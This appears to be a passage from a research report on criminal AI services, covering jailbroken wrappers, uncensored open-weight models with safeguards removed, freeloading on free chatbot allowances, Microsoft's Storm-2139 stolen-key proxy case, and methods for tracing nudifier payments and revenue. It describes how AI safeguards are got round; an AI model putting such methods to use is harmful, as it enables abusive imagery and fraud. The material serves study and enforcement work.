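The researchers asked the nine services to write attacks on two known flaws in a call-centre program. Of the 50 attempts, 22 compiled, but none worked. In a survey of 83 people, respondents recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of those written before such chatbots existed. These results are from 2023, and a service built on a current model could do far better.

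By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. The retirement applied to all users and was not a measure against crime, but it shows how much a wrapper depends on its supplier. The sellers could have moved to GPT-3.5, but they may not have bothered because it had safeguards to get around, while the two older models answered harmful requests as they were.

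### Models without safeguards

Anyone can change an open-weight model, including its safeguards. The 2025 study calls a model "uncensored" if it lacks effective protection against harmful requests. Some of these models never had safeguards, while others had safeguards that people removed by further training or by editing the part of the model that produces refusals.

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, held more than 700,000 language models in June 2024. Each takes ten minutes to install, so testing them all would take one machine over 13 years. The team instead used developers' published descriptions to map which models and training data each model was built from. It labelled 1,218 uncensored models and 171 datasets by hand, and a program used the map to infer the remaining labels. The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored, and the researchers confirmed this for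 all 84 that they checked at random.

About three-quarters of the models (8,647) were compressed copies of others, made to run on smaller machines. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose model that came without safeguards, and most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime.

To find out who uses such models, the team collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services in seven directories of AI tools. It kept 188 that seemed to generate uncensored text. In the introduction the researchers give the number of backend models behind them as 543, and in the detailed results as 636. Both totals come from the minority of applications whose backends they could identify. The results narrow as follows:

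| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text | 188 |
| Applications with at least one identified backend | 65 |
| Different open-weight models among those backends | 173 |
| Open-weight models confirmed as uncensored | 98 |
| Applications that used at least one of the 98 | 52 |

Not all 52 are malicious AI services in the sense used here. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play, much of which is lawful between adults, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. According to press reports, one role-play service, Muah.AI, had also hosted prompts about child sexual abuse. Muah.AI disguised its models by listing them as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", but the researchers learned from users' conversations on the messaging platform Discord that these were two versions of Dolphin, a freely available model.

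The choice of models was much wider here than on Poe and FlowGPT. The most common uncensored model, MythoMax-L2-13b, served 18 of the 52 applications, and the next two served ten and six. Forty-one applications used more than one model, and 37 combined uncensored models with commercial or safeguarded ones. Operators that use several models can lose one and continue with the others.

The team also searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for products such as WormGPT, sometimes including the scripts. These users compete with the paid services. They charge nothing and may run the model at home, so they leave hardly any supplier or payment to trace.

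### Commercial models on free allowances

Many companies offer limited free use of their models through a website or app. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines software that turns this free access into a general-purpose connection, which other programs can use as if they had a paid key. One project did this with the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle and used it to write code.

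The study covers 513 open-source projects that used 64 services. Just over half used the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. On 304 of the 1,588 routes from a project to a model, the software could choose or rotate between accounts, which let it spread requests over several free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 expressly prohibited at least one practice of this kind.

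The study excludes projects that rely only on paid subscriptions and does not examine what people generate, so it can't show how many criminal chatbots get their models this way. It does show that the software is easy to obtain. The ten most popular projects received 89 per cent of the "stars" that users award on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 90 projects shared parts of their development history. Ninety-three per cent of the projects date from 2026, which suggests rapid growth. That figure may exaggerate the growth, because such software stops working when a company changes its website, and developers may have deleted many of the older projects.

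### Storm-2139

The fullest public account of a trade in stolen access comes from a lawsuit. In July 2024, Phillip Misner, who leads Microsoft's response to AI incidents, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. According to Microsoft, his team cancelled the key and soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. Customers had left those keys exposed on a public platform.

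Microsoft named the network Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) sorts the members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied them to customers at various prices; and users, who made the images. The roles of creator and provider overlapped, and Microsoft attributes both to six people, whom it places in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Austria and the US state of Illinois.

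Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the service worked. A user typed a description of an image into a program on their own computer, which sent it to a proxy, a server between the user and Microsoft. The proxy added a stolen key and passed the request through Cloudflare's network to Azure, where OpenAI's image model DALL-E produced the picture. The picture went back to a server at an Amazon address in Virginia, which saved a copy, and then to the user. The proxy could also replace the file's record of origin with the group's own data.

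The supply chain ran through Microsoft, Cloudflare and Amazon, and part of the program's code was on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The group's customers needed no technical skill, and Microsoft estimates that they made thousands of harmful images.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in the federal court for eastern Virginia on 19 December 2024 (filing date from Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The court papers became public on 10 January 2025. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada expected the seizure to reveal who was behind the service and how it made money.

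Members of the network then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and the sender had a motive to make a rival look important.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named the four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. The lawsuit makes claims under US laws against computer fraud, the circumvention of copyright protection, false branding and racketeering, and two claims under Virginia law. For the copyright claim alone, Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 violations at $200 to $2,500 each, or $500,000 to $6.25 million.

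These are one party's allegations, and none of Microsoft's documents reports a judgment. The technical account is probably reliable, since the company held the logs for its own service. The claims about who did what are less certain. Microsoft also admitted that it did not know how the group had obtained all of the keys.

Three of the seven users listed in the amended complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. Even in a network known for abusive images, some customers seem to have wanted only free access. One defendant had adapted the proxy for Google's cloud, using what looked like stolen Google keys, and two others ran versions that worked with several companies' models. If Microsoft had locked the group out completely, those proxies would still have worked with other providers.

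### What each supplier can see and stop

A model company can see the most. Microsoft, for example, stores requests and results on its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days. Software checks them for harmful content and patterns of abuse, staff review what it flags, and the company can warn the customer or close the account. But if a service uses a stolen key, the records lead to the key's owner. A proxy also hides which user sent which request, and Microsoft has no stored requests to review from customers it has allowed to switch off abuse monitoring.

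Platforms such as Poe and FlowGPT can read a chatbot's instructions as well as its description, and can delete the chatbot. The 2024 team reported its findings to both platforms. Poe asked for the names, and FlowGPT did not reply. Afterwards, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available, and the team could not tell whether its reports had caused any of the removals. XXXGPT's sellers kept a demonstration copy on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024.

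A site that hosts models can see who uploads a file and how often people download it, but not what they do with it. Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only when users report them. It could search for them itself, as the 2025 team did. Removing them would have a limited effect, though, because 3,826 of the 11,598 models were also on at least one of five other sites. Licences offer another way to object, but the model's owner would have to complain. Of the 52 applications, 25 used models whose terms forbid such commercial use.

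The company that rents out computers knows who pays, how long the machines run and how much data passes through them, but it doesn't normally see what the customer runs. Microsoft's filters and 30-day records apply to its OpenAI service, so they don't cover a customer who rents an empty machine from Microsoft and installs an open-weight model. Outsiders will also struggle to identify the rental company, because the machine that generates the images only has to communicate with the operator's own server and needs no public address.

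In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and the rental service Vast.ai should check the data that customers use to train models. Checking the data might catch some of the 1,620 uncensored models made by training, but not the compressed copies, which need no training data.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't cancel their access, read their requests or withdraw the file. OpenAI ended three criminal services by retiring two old models, but the developers of MythoMax, an open-weight model, can't do the same to the 18 applications that use it.

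## Following the payments

An operator who runs an open-weight model on rented machines may need nothing from an AI company, but still has to collect money from customers. The money usually passes through a bank, a payment company or a cryptocurrency exchange, which keeps records of whom it pays. An outsider can obtain a few of those records by going through the same payment steps as a customer, sometimes without spending anything.

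### A card payment from the checkout to the bank

A Visa or Mastercard payment involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the acquiring bank and the merchant (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). The cardholder types the card number into a checkout page, and the merchant sends it with the price to the acquiring bank, often through a payment processor. The acquiring bank then asks the issuing bank for approval over the card network. If the issuing bank agrees, it sets the money aside, a step called authorisation. The money moves in a second step, settlement, typically about a day later. A merchant can get an authorisation and never settle it, and the hold on the customer's money then eventually lapses.

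Each stage leaves different evidence.

| Where the researcher looks | What the researcher can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The service's pricing page | Logos and advertised payment methods | Whether any of them works |
| The checkout page | Its domain, the merchant name in the small print, the processor's scripts, sometimes an account identifier | The acquiring bank |
| The researcher's card statement | The merchant's name as the card issuer received it | Who is behind that name |
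| The card issuer's full record | The acquiring bank and its country, the merchant's identifier, a code for the type of business | Whether the bank knew what it was helping to sell |

The checkout page takes only a few minutes to examine. Bellingcat's *How to Get Started* (2024) describes a nudifier that advertised free images and asked for money only after the investigators had signed up. Its card payment button opened a page on a different domain, where the small print asked customers to let a business called Aiphotos.art charge their card. The investigators opened the browser's developer tools, which list every file a page has loaded, and found a script from Stripe, a large payment processor. The nudifier was sending customers through a decoy site so that its sales would look to Stripe like sales by Aiphotos.art. Stripe closed the account when Bellingcat asked about it.

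Sellers in this trade often take payments through decoy websites. CBS News reports that the nudifier Clothoff and other sites sent payments through websites that pretended to sell flowers or photography lessons. Bellingcat found that a Clothoff salesperson gave customers a link to an apparent computer repair shop, where PayPal handled the payment. Anyone who opens a decoy's home page directly will probably see only the fake shop, so a researcher has to start from the nudifier and save each address along the way.

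The decoys can also link nudifiers to one another. Bellingcat found that the payment pages of Clothoff and three other nudifiers used the same template, and that three of the four pages named the same company as copyright holder. A matching account identifier on two sites' checkout pages is stronger evidence, because it means the money goes into one account. PayPal's checkout pages contained such identifiers when researchers studied booters.

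Payment options can vary with the visitor's country, and a service's website may offer different options than its Telegram bot. A team that checks from only one country and on only one channel may miss some of them.

A Visa logo is much weaker evidence of a working payment account than a checkout that opens. Anybody can copy the logo, and operators have good reason to display it because customers trust it. A processor's script shows that someone once connected the page to that processor or used a template that included the connection, but the processor may have closed the account since. Scripts can also be missing where a payment account exists. In the Stripe case, the script was on the decoy's checkout page, so a program that scanned only the nudifier's pages could have missed it.

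### What the card issuer can add

A cardholder normally sees little more than a merchant name and an amount. McCoy's team worked with several card issuers to get the full data for each purchase the team made. These data included the acquiring bank at both authorisation and settlement, the bank's country, its identifier for the merchant and the text that appears on the statement.

The merchant identifier is useful for grouping sites by operator. The online pharmacy programme 33Drugs used one account at a Latvian bank for over a year, and no other programme in the study shared it. Two other programmes, Rx-Partners and Stimul-cash, used the same accounts throughout the study because the owners of one had bought the other. But some programmes shared an account for a few months and then stopped, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had hired the same payment provider. A shared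 account therefore shows a business connection, but not necessarily common ownership.

The record also does not prove that the bank knew who its customer was. Some merchants sell others the use of their accounts, and some intermediaries register shell companies with banks and run many sellers' transactions through them. A bank that processes a nudifier's payments may therefore have approved the account for a different business, such as a photography school.

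A refused payment doesn't show that a seller has lost its bank. McCoy's team attempted 676 orders over two years, and 429 succeeded, but some refusals came from sellers who had become good at recognising test buyers.

### The 2011 spam study

Levchenko and colleagues used card records to map a whole trade. Their study drew on nearly one billion web addresses from August to October 2010. Some came from other organisations' feeds, and the rest came from spam-sending programs that the team ran under its own control. Automated browsers visited enough of the addresses to cover the domains that appear in 98 per cent of them.

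The team then tried to buy from the major affiliate programmes and store brands among the 45 it had identified, several times where possible. It attempted 120 purchases. The issuing bank authorised 76, of which 56 settled, and 49 of those orders arrived. Of the other seven, two came after the team's mailbox lease had ended, and one seller promised a refund that hadn't appeared three months later.

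The evidence about banks comes from the 76 authorisations, because the issuer's record already identified the acquiring bank at authorisation. The team counted 13 acquiring banks, although its table lists 14. The banks were in places as far apart as Iceland, Georgia and Mauritius.

The researchers could not buy from all 69,000 domains in the study, so they assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this, with two exceptions. They then weighted each programme by its share of the spam in their feeds, leaving out spam from the botnet programs because each botnet mostly advertised a few programmes and would have distorted the shares. Adding up the published volumes for the programmes that used each bank gives roughly the following.

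| Acquiring bank | Main programmes | Share of spam volume |
|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | RX-Promotion, Mailien, GlavMed | 63% |
| St. Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank | ZedCash's herbal and replica brands | 17% |
| DnB Nord, Latvia | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 15% |
| All the others | Software shops and small pharmacies | 5% |

The first three rows give the study's best-known figure, that 95 per cent of the goods were paid for through three banks. The figure is weighted by the volume of advertising, so a programme that sent a lot of spam and sold little would count for more than one that sold more with less spam. The study had no sales data to correct for this. Azerigazbank also looks less dominant if each programme counts once, as it served only six of the 45.

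Sellers had more choice at the other links in the chain. More than 80 registrars and more than 450 hosting networks each served only one programme. The largest web host, a Romanian company, carried just over 10 per cent of the spam-advertised sites by volume. Hosting from companies that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month.

Product suppliers are a less clear case. The team identified 13 of them, the same as the number of banks, so the number of banks can't explain why payment was special. The team guessed that suppliers were plentiful because programmes shared them only to a modest extent and wholesale websites listed many more, but it had ordered only a few products. The evidence about the banks is firmer. The researchers found no payment provider willing to open an account in under five days, and McCoy's team later reported that providers commonly withheld 10 per cent of a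 risky merchant's revenue for three to six months.

The team kept buying for four months after the main study. Many programmes stayed with the same bank, and those that moved nearly always went to another bank already on the list. The only newcomer was Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, which took over three of the largest programmes around 25 January 2011. The set of banks was less stable over a longer period, so the 2010 study is best understood as a snapshot. McCoy and colleagues, whose two years of data include the 2010 purchases, found 30 banks handling payments for 40 pharmacy and software programmes, though five of the 30 appeared only once or twice. Both teams paid only with Visa cards, so neither study covers payments by Mastercard.

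One failed order in the follow-up suggests a cheaper test. The card had too little money on it, and the seller promptly retried the payment through two other banks, which the researchers could identify. A failed payment can apparently reveal the acquiring bank while the seller receives nothing. This would answer much of the objection that test purchases fund the operators of nudifiers, though a team would need legal advice before using a card it knew would fail.

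Spam sellers were also surprisingly honest with the banks about what they sold. Each card payment carries a code for the merchant's line of business. All the software purchases had the code for software shops, and 85 per cent of the pharmacy purchases had the code for pharmacies. Levchenko and colleagues suggest that this was because Visa imposed large fines on acquiring banks for miscoded accounts. The exceptions included a minor programme that sold pills through an American bank as electronics. Similarly, payments to a nudifier that hides behind a flower shop will probably carry a florist's code. Researchers could not then use the code to find the nudifier, and would have to start from its own checkout.

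### How nudifiers take money

The two main surveys of nudifiers disagree so much about payment that they could be describing different trades.

| Payment method | Gibson and colleagues: 20 sites examined by hand, July 2024 | ISD: 181 sites scanned automatically, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 17 (85%) | 24 (13%) |
| PayPal | 8 (40%) | 20 (11%) |
| Payment cards | 7 (35%) | Visa on 19 (10%), Mastercard on 14 (8%) |
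| Square | Not listed | 39 (22%) |
| Stripe | Not listed | 27 (15%) |

Gibson and colleagues found that five sites took only cryptocurrency and that four sites offered a 10 to 20 per cent discount for using it. Three accepted Apple's wallet and two accepted Patreon, a service for paying artists and writers by subscription. Steam skins (tradable decorations for video games) and several payment apps appeared on one site each. The paper's discussion section counts 16 sites that took cryptocurrency, rather than 17, and reports that all of them used a gateway, a company that handles cryptocurrency payments for merchants. These are the options the sites showed visitors in the United States, and some may not have worked.

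The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) used a program to search the 181 sites in its study for the names, logos and scripts of payment companies. It warns that a match doesn't confirm that the site is a customer of the company. This evidence can be weak. The Stripe figure, for example, combines 25 sites that mentioned Stripe in their content with only two where the program detected a script. The Square figure may be less reliable still, because "square" is also an ordinary word and image generators often let customers choose a square picture. ISD doesn't say whether it excluded such matches.

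The share of sites accepting cryptocurrency probably has not fallen from 85 to 13 per cent. ISD's list includes general image editors, which may have less need of it. The larger reason for the gap is probably that many sites show their payment options only after a customer signs in and chooses a plan, and automated scans rarely get that far. The 24 sites found to accept cryptocurrency are therefore a minimum. The card figures are not, because some of the sites counted may not take cards.

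ISD's analysts learned much more by tracing payments by hand on 28 of the busier sites. Card buttons there often led to cryptocurrency companies. The customer enters a card number in a familiar form, and an intermediary charges the card and pays the nudifier in cryptocurrency. Bellingcat had described one version of this in 2024, in which a nudifier gave customers a code and sent them to Alchemy Pay, which accepted Visa, Mastercard, Apple Pay and Google Pay.

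A test purchase on such a site would identify the intermediary's acquiring bank, and the card issuer would probably see a purchase of cryptocurrency. The acquiring bank may not know that nudifiers are involved, because its customer is the intermediary. The intermediary's name is therefore more useful than the bank's for mapping the trade, and the checkout page often shows it without a purchase. ISD doesn't say how many of the 28 sites worked this way, so nobody yet knows how many apparent card payments are really cryptocurrency payments.

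Telegram Stars, an in-app currency, go through another kind of intermediary, because customers can buy them through Apple's or Google's app store. A customer can pay with the card stored on the phone, then spend the Stars on a nudifying bot. The card issuer sees an app store purchase. Apple and Google see the purchase of Stars, but probably not what the customer spent them on. Many of the bots take only Stars or other in-app payments, so a test purchase from one of them would reveal little about its operator, whose account only Telegram can see.

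Other services pay people to receive the money. ISD describes a nudifier with more than a million visitors a month that accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and also relied on "dealers". Dealers took payments from customers through their personal accounts on Venmo, Cash App, Zelle, Revolut and similar apps, so a sale looked like one person sending money to another. They then forwarded the money, presumably after keeping a share. The operators recruited them with a public Google form that promised $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

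Researchers can learn a dealer's details by asking how to pay. When Bellingcat asked Clothoff about PhonePe, an Indian payment app, it received a QR code for a private individual's account. The name on the account leads to the lowest level of the business. The dealer may not know who runs the service, or may be using someone else's account, so researchers should report the account to the payment company and not publish the name. The Google form used for recruitment may be a better lead, because Google can see which account created it.

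Clothoff's dealers also used shops that had nothing to do with images. They told customers to buy a particular video game key from a seller on the marketplace G2A, then added coins to the customers' Clothoff accounts. G2A suspended the sellers after Bellingcat's investigation. A Telegram bot sent customers to AIPhoto, a seller on a similar marketplace, IGV. AIPhoto made about 200 sales in a week. Marketplaces like these are worth checking because, unlike a nudifier's own checkout, they may show sales numbers publicly.

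### Tracing cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment in a public ledger, which shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. An address works like an account number and doesn't include the owner's name. Anyone who knows a nudifier's address can look up what it has received and where the money went. The ledger doesn't show what a payment was for, so it doesn't distinguish customers' payments from the operator's own transfers.

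Published payment addresses are the easiest to use. ISD's program found them on 20 of the 181 sites. Two sites that publish the same address almost certainly pay the same person, because an operator who copied a rival's page without changing the address would send customers' payments to the rival. A shared account with a cryptocurrency company can also link sites. Clothoff and another nudifier, DrawNudes, both sent customers to a Coinbase account called "ClothOffAI".

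An operator usually has many addresses, so the next step is to work out which ones belong together. The standard method for Bitcoin uses the way that wallets spend money. A Bitcoin wallet holds separate sums, one for each payment received, and must spend each sum whole, like a banknote. In an invented example, an operator has 0.020 bitcoin at address A and 0.015 at address B, and wants to pay someone 0.030. Neither sum is large enough, so the wallet combines them. Ignoring the fee:

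0.020 (from A) + 0.015 (from B) = 0.030 (to the payee) + 0.005 (change, to a new address C)

The payment needs the secret keys for both A and B, so one person probably controls both. C probably belongs to the same person, but this is less certain, because the ledger doesn't label the change and the researcher has to guess which of the two outgoing sums it is. Repeating these inferences over thousands of transactions can link one published address to hundreds of others.

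The method gives false results when one transaction combines money from different people. Some services combine payments deliberately to confuse anyone following the money. Exchanges and payment companies do it routinely because they hold many customers' coins together. One such transaction can cause the method to group a nudifier with thousands of unrelated businesses, just as a shared CDN address can cause unrelated websites to be grouped together.

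Grouping is also less useful for some other currencies. On the ledgers that carry USDT, the dollar-linked currency in which one nudifier pays its affiliates, an ordinary transfer has a single sender, so there are no combined payments to analyse. Researchers instead look for many addresses that forward their balances to the same address. A few currencies, such as Monero, hide the sender, receiver and amount from outsiders.

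Most operators eventually want ordinary money, and many get it by selling their coins on an exchange. Exchanges typically give each customer a personal deposit address and later move the coins into large shared wallets. Analysts can identify the shared wallets by making small deposits and seeing where the coins go. If a nudifier's coins reach an address that always forwards its balance to one of these wallets, that address is probably a customer's deposit address at the exchange.

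Outsiders can usually follow the money only as far as an exchange, because the exchange pays all its customers from the same shared wallets. They know which exchange it is, and the dates and amounts of the deposits. The exchange may know the customer's name and hold a copy of a passport, and police can demand these if the exchange is within their jurisdiction. Even then, the account may belong to a dealer or to a trader who buys coins for cash, so the name is a lead that investigators still have to check.

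### A new address for every sale

All of this depends on having an address to start with, and ISD's examination of 28 sites showed why the program found so few. Several payment companies create a new address for each transaction and display it only after the customer chooses a plan and a currency. A program that reads public pages never gets that far, and someone who opens the checkout by hand gets an address with no history.

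If a nudifier makes 1,000 sales in a month this way, its income is spread over 1,000 addresses that each received one payment. They are all on the public ledger, but nothing there identifies them as the nudifier's. Opening the checkout 1,000 times wouldn't help, because it would only produce 1,000 new addresses that no customer had paid into.

A small test payment gives the researcher one address that has received money. When someone collects the coins, the researcher can see where they go. On Bitcoin, the collector often empties many addresses in one transaction. If that transaction draws on the address the researcher paid and 49 others, the same company or person probably handled the payments to those 49 too.

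The main risk is mistaking the gateway's money for the nudifier's. Gibson and colleagues found a gateway behind every site in their cryptocurrency count, and Bellingcat identified two gateways, NOWPayments and Plisio, behind Clothoff's network. If a gateway collects coins for all its merchants in one wallet, other payments into that wallet may have bought books or web hosting. A researcher who has paid the nudifier can check this by paying the same amount, in the same currency, to an ordinary shop that uses the same gateway. If both payments end up in the same wallet, it belongs to the gateway, and its balance doesn't measure the nudifier's income. If the nudifier's payment goes elsewhere, it more likely went to the operator's own wallet. Two or three more payments to the nudifier on different days would show whether the operator keeps using that wallet.

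A test payment costs a few dollars plus the network's fee, but it raises the same ethical question as any other payment to a nudifier. It may also take time, since some collectors wait until an address holds enough to be worth emptying. The researcher should pay from a new wallet with no connection to earlier purchases, because the operator can also read the ledger and could otherwise trace the payment to the research team.

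Some checkout pages leave a trace before any money moves. Clothoff and DrawNudes sent customers to Plisio payment pages with the same account name and picture. These shared details link the two nudifiers even if every sale uses a new payment address, and Plisio could find the account from them.

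## Estimating customers and revenue

Following the payments shows which companies handle a service's money, but seldom how much the service earns. The amount matters because a company or police force can act against only a few services and wants to start with those that have the most customers. Size also affects how well an operator can recover from losing a supplier. Karami and colleagues estimated that a dedicated card-processing account cost $25,000 to $50,000, including fees and possible fines. Illicit pharmacies that took millions of dollars a month could afford that. Asylum Stresser, a booter, earned about $35,000 in 18 months, so one account would have used up most or all of its income.

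Guesses about the revenue of criminal businesses can be wildly wrong. Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, in *Show Me the Money* (2011), recall an IBM representative's claim that one spamming botnet was earning close to $2 million a day. *Spamalytics*, a study of the same botnet, estimated at most $9,500 a day. Outsiders have four main ways to make better estimates, each prone to a different kind of error.

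### Visitors, conversion rate and price

The simplest method needs only a traffic estimate, a price list and an assumption about how many visitors pay:

Revenue = visitors × conversion rate × average payment

Suppose that a nudifier has one million visitors a month and each buyer spends $10.

| Share of visitors who pay | Buyers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | $50,000 |
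| 2% | 20,000 | $200,000 |

Revenue is twenty times higher in the last row than in the first, although the site, its traffic and its prices are the same. The conversion rate is also the figure outsiders know least about.

Conversion rates can differ a lot even within one business. Kanich and colleagues obtained five days of logs from a hacked server that supplied pictures to the shops of EvaPharmacy, an affiliate programme. About 0.5 per cent of visitors put something in their shopping cart, though some of them will have left without paying. The rate was 0.72 per cent for visitors from the United States and 0.09 per cent for those from the Philippines. Two nudifiers with equal traffic could therefore have very different sales if their visitors come from different countries.

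Multiplying visits by a conversion rate measured per visitor overstates revenue, because the same person can visit more than once. The ten busiest sites on the list from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) received about 54 million visits a month, while all 181 sites together had about 40 million monthly visitors. The average visitor to the top ten therefore came at least 1.3 times a month, so this method would overstate revenue by a third or more.

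The $10 price can instead make the estimate too low. ISD found bundles of credits for $9.99 to $49.99 and subscriptions for $9.99 to $19.99 a month, so $10 is at the bottom of both ranges. The estimate also leaves out any second purchase in the same month, and Indicator reports that the most popular nudifiers seem to have a reliable stream of repeat customers.

### Order numbers

Many online shops number their orders in sequence. A researcher who buys twice can subtract one order number from the other to learn how many orders the shop received in between:

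Orders per day = (second order number − first order number) / days between the purchases

If a researcher's first purchase is order 52,300 and a second, exactly seven days later, is order 53,000, the shop has numbered 700 orders in seven days, or 100 a day, including the researcher's second purchase.

Kanich and colleagues used this method on seven pharmacy programmes and three that sold counterfeit software. Each programme processed the orders of all its affiliates together, so two purchases were enough to measure the whole programme. The team placed 202 orders and found another 122 order numbers on a forum where affiliates of the GlavMed programme complained about unpaid commissions.

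The method works only if the order number rises by the same amount with every order. To test this, the team placed pairs of orders five to ten seconds apart. In most programmes the second order received the next number. At RX-Promotion the numbers were always odd, which meant that the counter rose by two each time. Its counter rose by 455 a day, so it received about 227 orders a day, half what the team would have estimated without the test.

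The order numbers might also have come from a clock, in which case they would rise steadily regardless of sales. To test this, the team drew a straight line through each programme's order numbers over time. Many purchases were hours away from the line, as one would expect if sales went up and down. The team had already left out one pharmacy programme whose order numbers seemed to contain the time of purchase.

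The seven pharmacy programmes received more than 82,000 orders a month and the software programmes more than 37,000. These are upper limits, because the shops usually issued the order number before the bank approved the card, and the counts therefore include orders whose payments failed.

The team estimated revenue from orders using three average prices. EvaPharmacy's roughly 27,000 monthly orders would bring in $1.3 million if everyone bought the cheapest popular product in the smallest quantity. Weighting the products by popularity gave $2.4 million, and using the $100 average from *Spamalytics* gave $2.7 million.

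A year later, in *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues checked the method against the sellers' own records, using leaked data from GlavMed, its sister programme SpamIt, and RX-Promotion. At GlavMed and SpamIt, the true number of orders was 8 to 35 per cent lower than the order numbers implied. But the average order was worth $115 at GlavMed and $135 at SpamIt, above the assumed $100. The two errors largely cancelled out, and the revenue estimates came within 6 per cent for GlavMed and 13 per cent for SpamIt. The errors may not cancel out elsewhere. If the assumed price is right but the count still includes unpaid orders, the estimate will be too high.

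Even so, the method was much more accurate than guessing a conversion rate. It gave a total of about 86,000 pharmacy orders a month, which McCoy and colleagues contrast with an estimate of more than 640,000 by Leontiadis and colleagues, who had to estimate both traffic and sales. The two teams did not cover exactly the same pharmacies, but that probably does not explain the whole gap.

The main drawback of using this method on a nudifier is that the researcher has to buy from it twice. Many shops issue the order number before they check the card, so starting a payment and abandoning it may be enough. The researcher must check who issues the number, because a number from a payment company may count the orders of all its merchants. Account numbers can be subtracted in the same way. Two registrations a week apart would give the number of new accounts that week, if the site numbers them in sequence.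 An operator can defeat both methods by using random numbers.

### Wallet receipts

If an operator takes cryptocurrency, researchers can add up what its addresses have received:

Revenue = payments into the operator's addresses, at the exchange rate on the day − transfers that were not sales

The revenue estimate assumes that the researchers have found all the operator's addresses and no one else's. Missing addresses make the estimate too low, while including other people's addresses or counting the same money twice makes it too high. For example, if a customer pays $50 into one address and the operator moves it to another, adding up the money received by both addresses gives $100.

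*Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) measured how large these errors can be by reproducing the methods of earlier studies in one program. Some of the methods greatly overestimated revenue, although many researchers had believed that such estimates are always too low. Missing addresses also had a large effect. For DeadBolt, a ransomware that attacks servers, a nearly complete set of addresses gave revenue of $2.47 million, 39 times the estimate from two popular internet scanning services.

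Revenue estimates for nudifiers can be too low or too high. Counting only payments to the few addresses they publish leaves out every sale paid to a one-time address, while counting all payments to a gateway's shared wallet may include other shops' sales.

Wallet records also omit money that arrives by other routes. Asylum received 99.4 per cent of its revenue through PayPal and the rest through MoneyBookers, so a count of its cryptocurrency receipts would have found no revenue. Researchers can correct for this only if they know what share of sales reaches the wallet. If a nudifier's wallet receives $20,000 a month, its monthly sales are $40,000 if that share is half and $200,000 if it is a tenth. The share can be larger than the share of customers who choose to pay in cryptocurrency, because some card payments also reach the nudifier as cryptocurrency.

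### Leaked databases

Sometimes a rival or a hacker publishes an operator's own records. Researchers can then calculate revenue by subtracting refunds from completed payments, without assuming a conversion rate, but they have to assume that the records are genuine and complete.

The pharmacy databases came out of a feud in which each side obtained and released information about the other's business. McCoy and colleagues found every test order they had placed with the programmes in earlier studies, with the correct details. They also matched instructions in leaked chat logs to payments in the databases. People who work against denial-of-service attacks found their own test accounts in the leaked Asylum data. Karami and colleagues compared the payments listed for Lizard Stresser, another booter, with the public Bitcoin ledger.

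Genuine records still need cleaning. SpamIt's database had 1,145,521 customer records, but only 693,319 belonged to people who had paid. Many of the others came from recipients of spam who had filled in the order form to vent their anger. After the team merged records with the same name, address and email, 535,365 customers remained, so counting every record would have more than doubled the estimate.

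Karami and colleagues compared the two leaked booter databases with data from a third booter, which they call VDO. VDO published a list of users who had recently logged in and marked those who had paid. The team copied this list every ten minutes for eight weeks.

| | Asylum Stresser | VDO | Lizard Stresser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2011 to March 2013 | December 2014 to February 2015 | Two weeks from late December 2014 |
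| Payment methods | PayPal, MoneyBookers | PayPal, Bitcoin | Bitcoin |
| Users | 26,075 | 11,975 | 12,935 |
| Payers | 3,963 | 2,779 | 176 |
| Share of users who paid | 15.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |
| Revenue | $35,382 | $52,773 | $3,368 |
| Revenue per payer | $8.93 | $18.99 | $19.14 |

VDO's revenue estimate is the $18.99 subscription price multiplied by 2,779 payers, so it can't serve as a check on the first method. It would be too low if some users renewed during the eight weeks and too high if some bought a cheaper plan. VDO's 23 per cent is not quite comparable with Asylum's 15 per cent, because it covers only people who logged in during those eight weeks, while Asylum's covers everyone in its registration records, some of whom may have signed up once and never returned.

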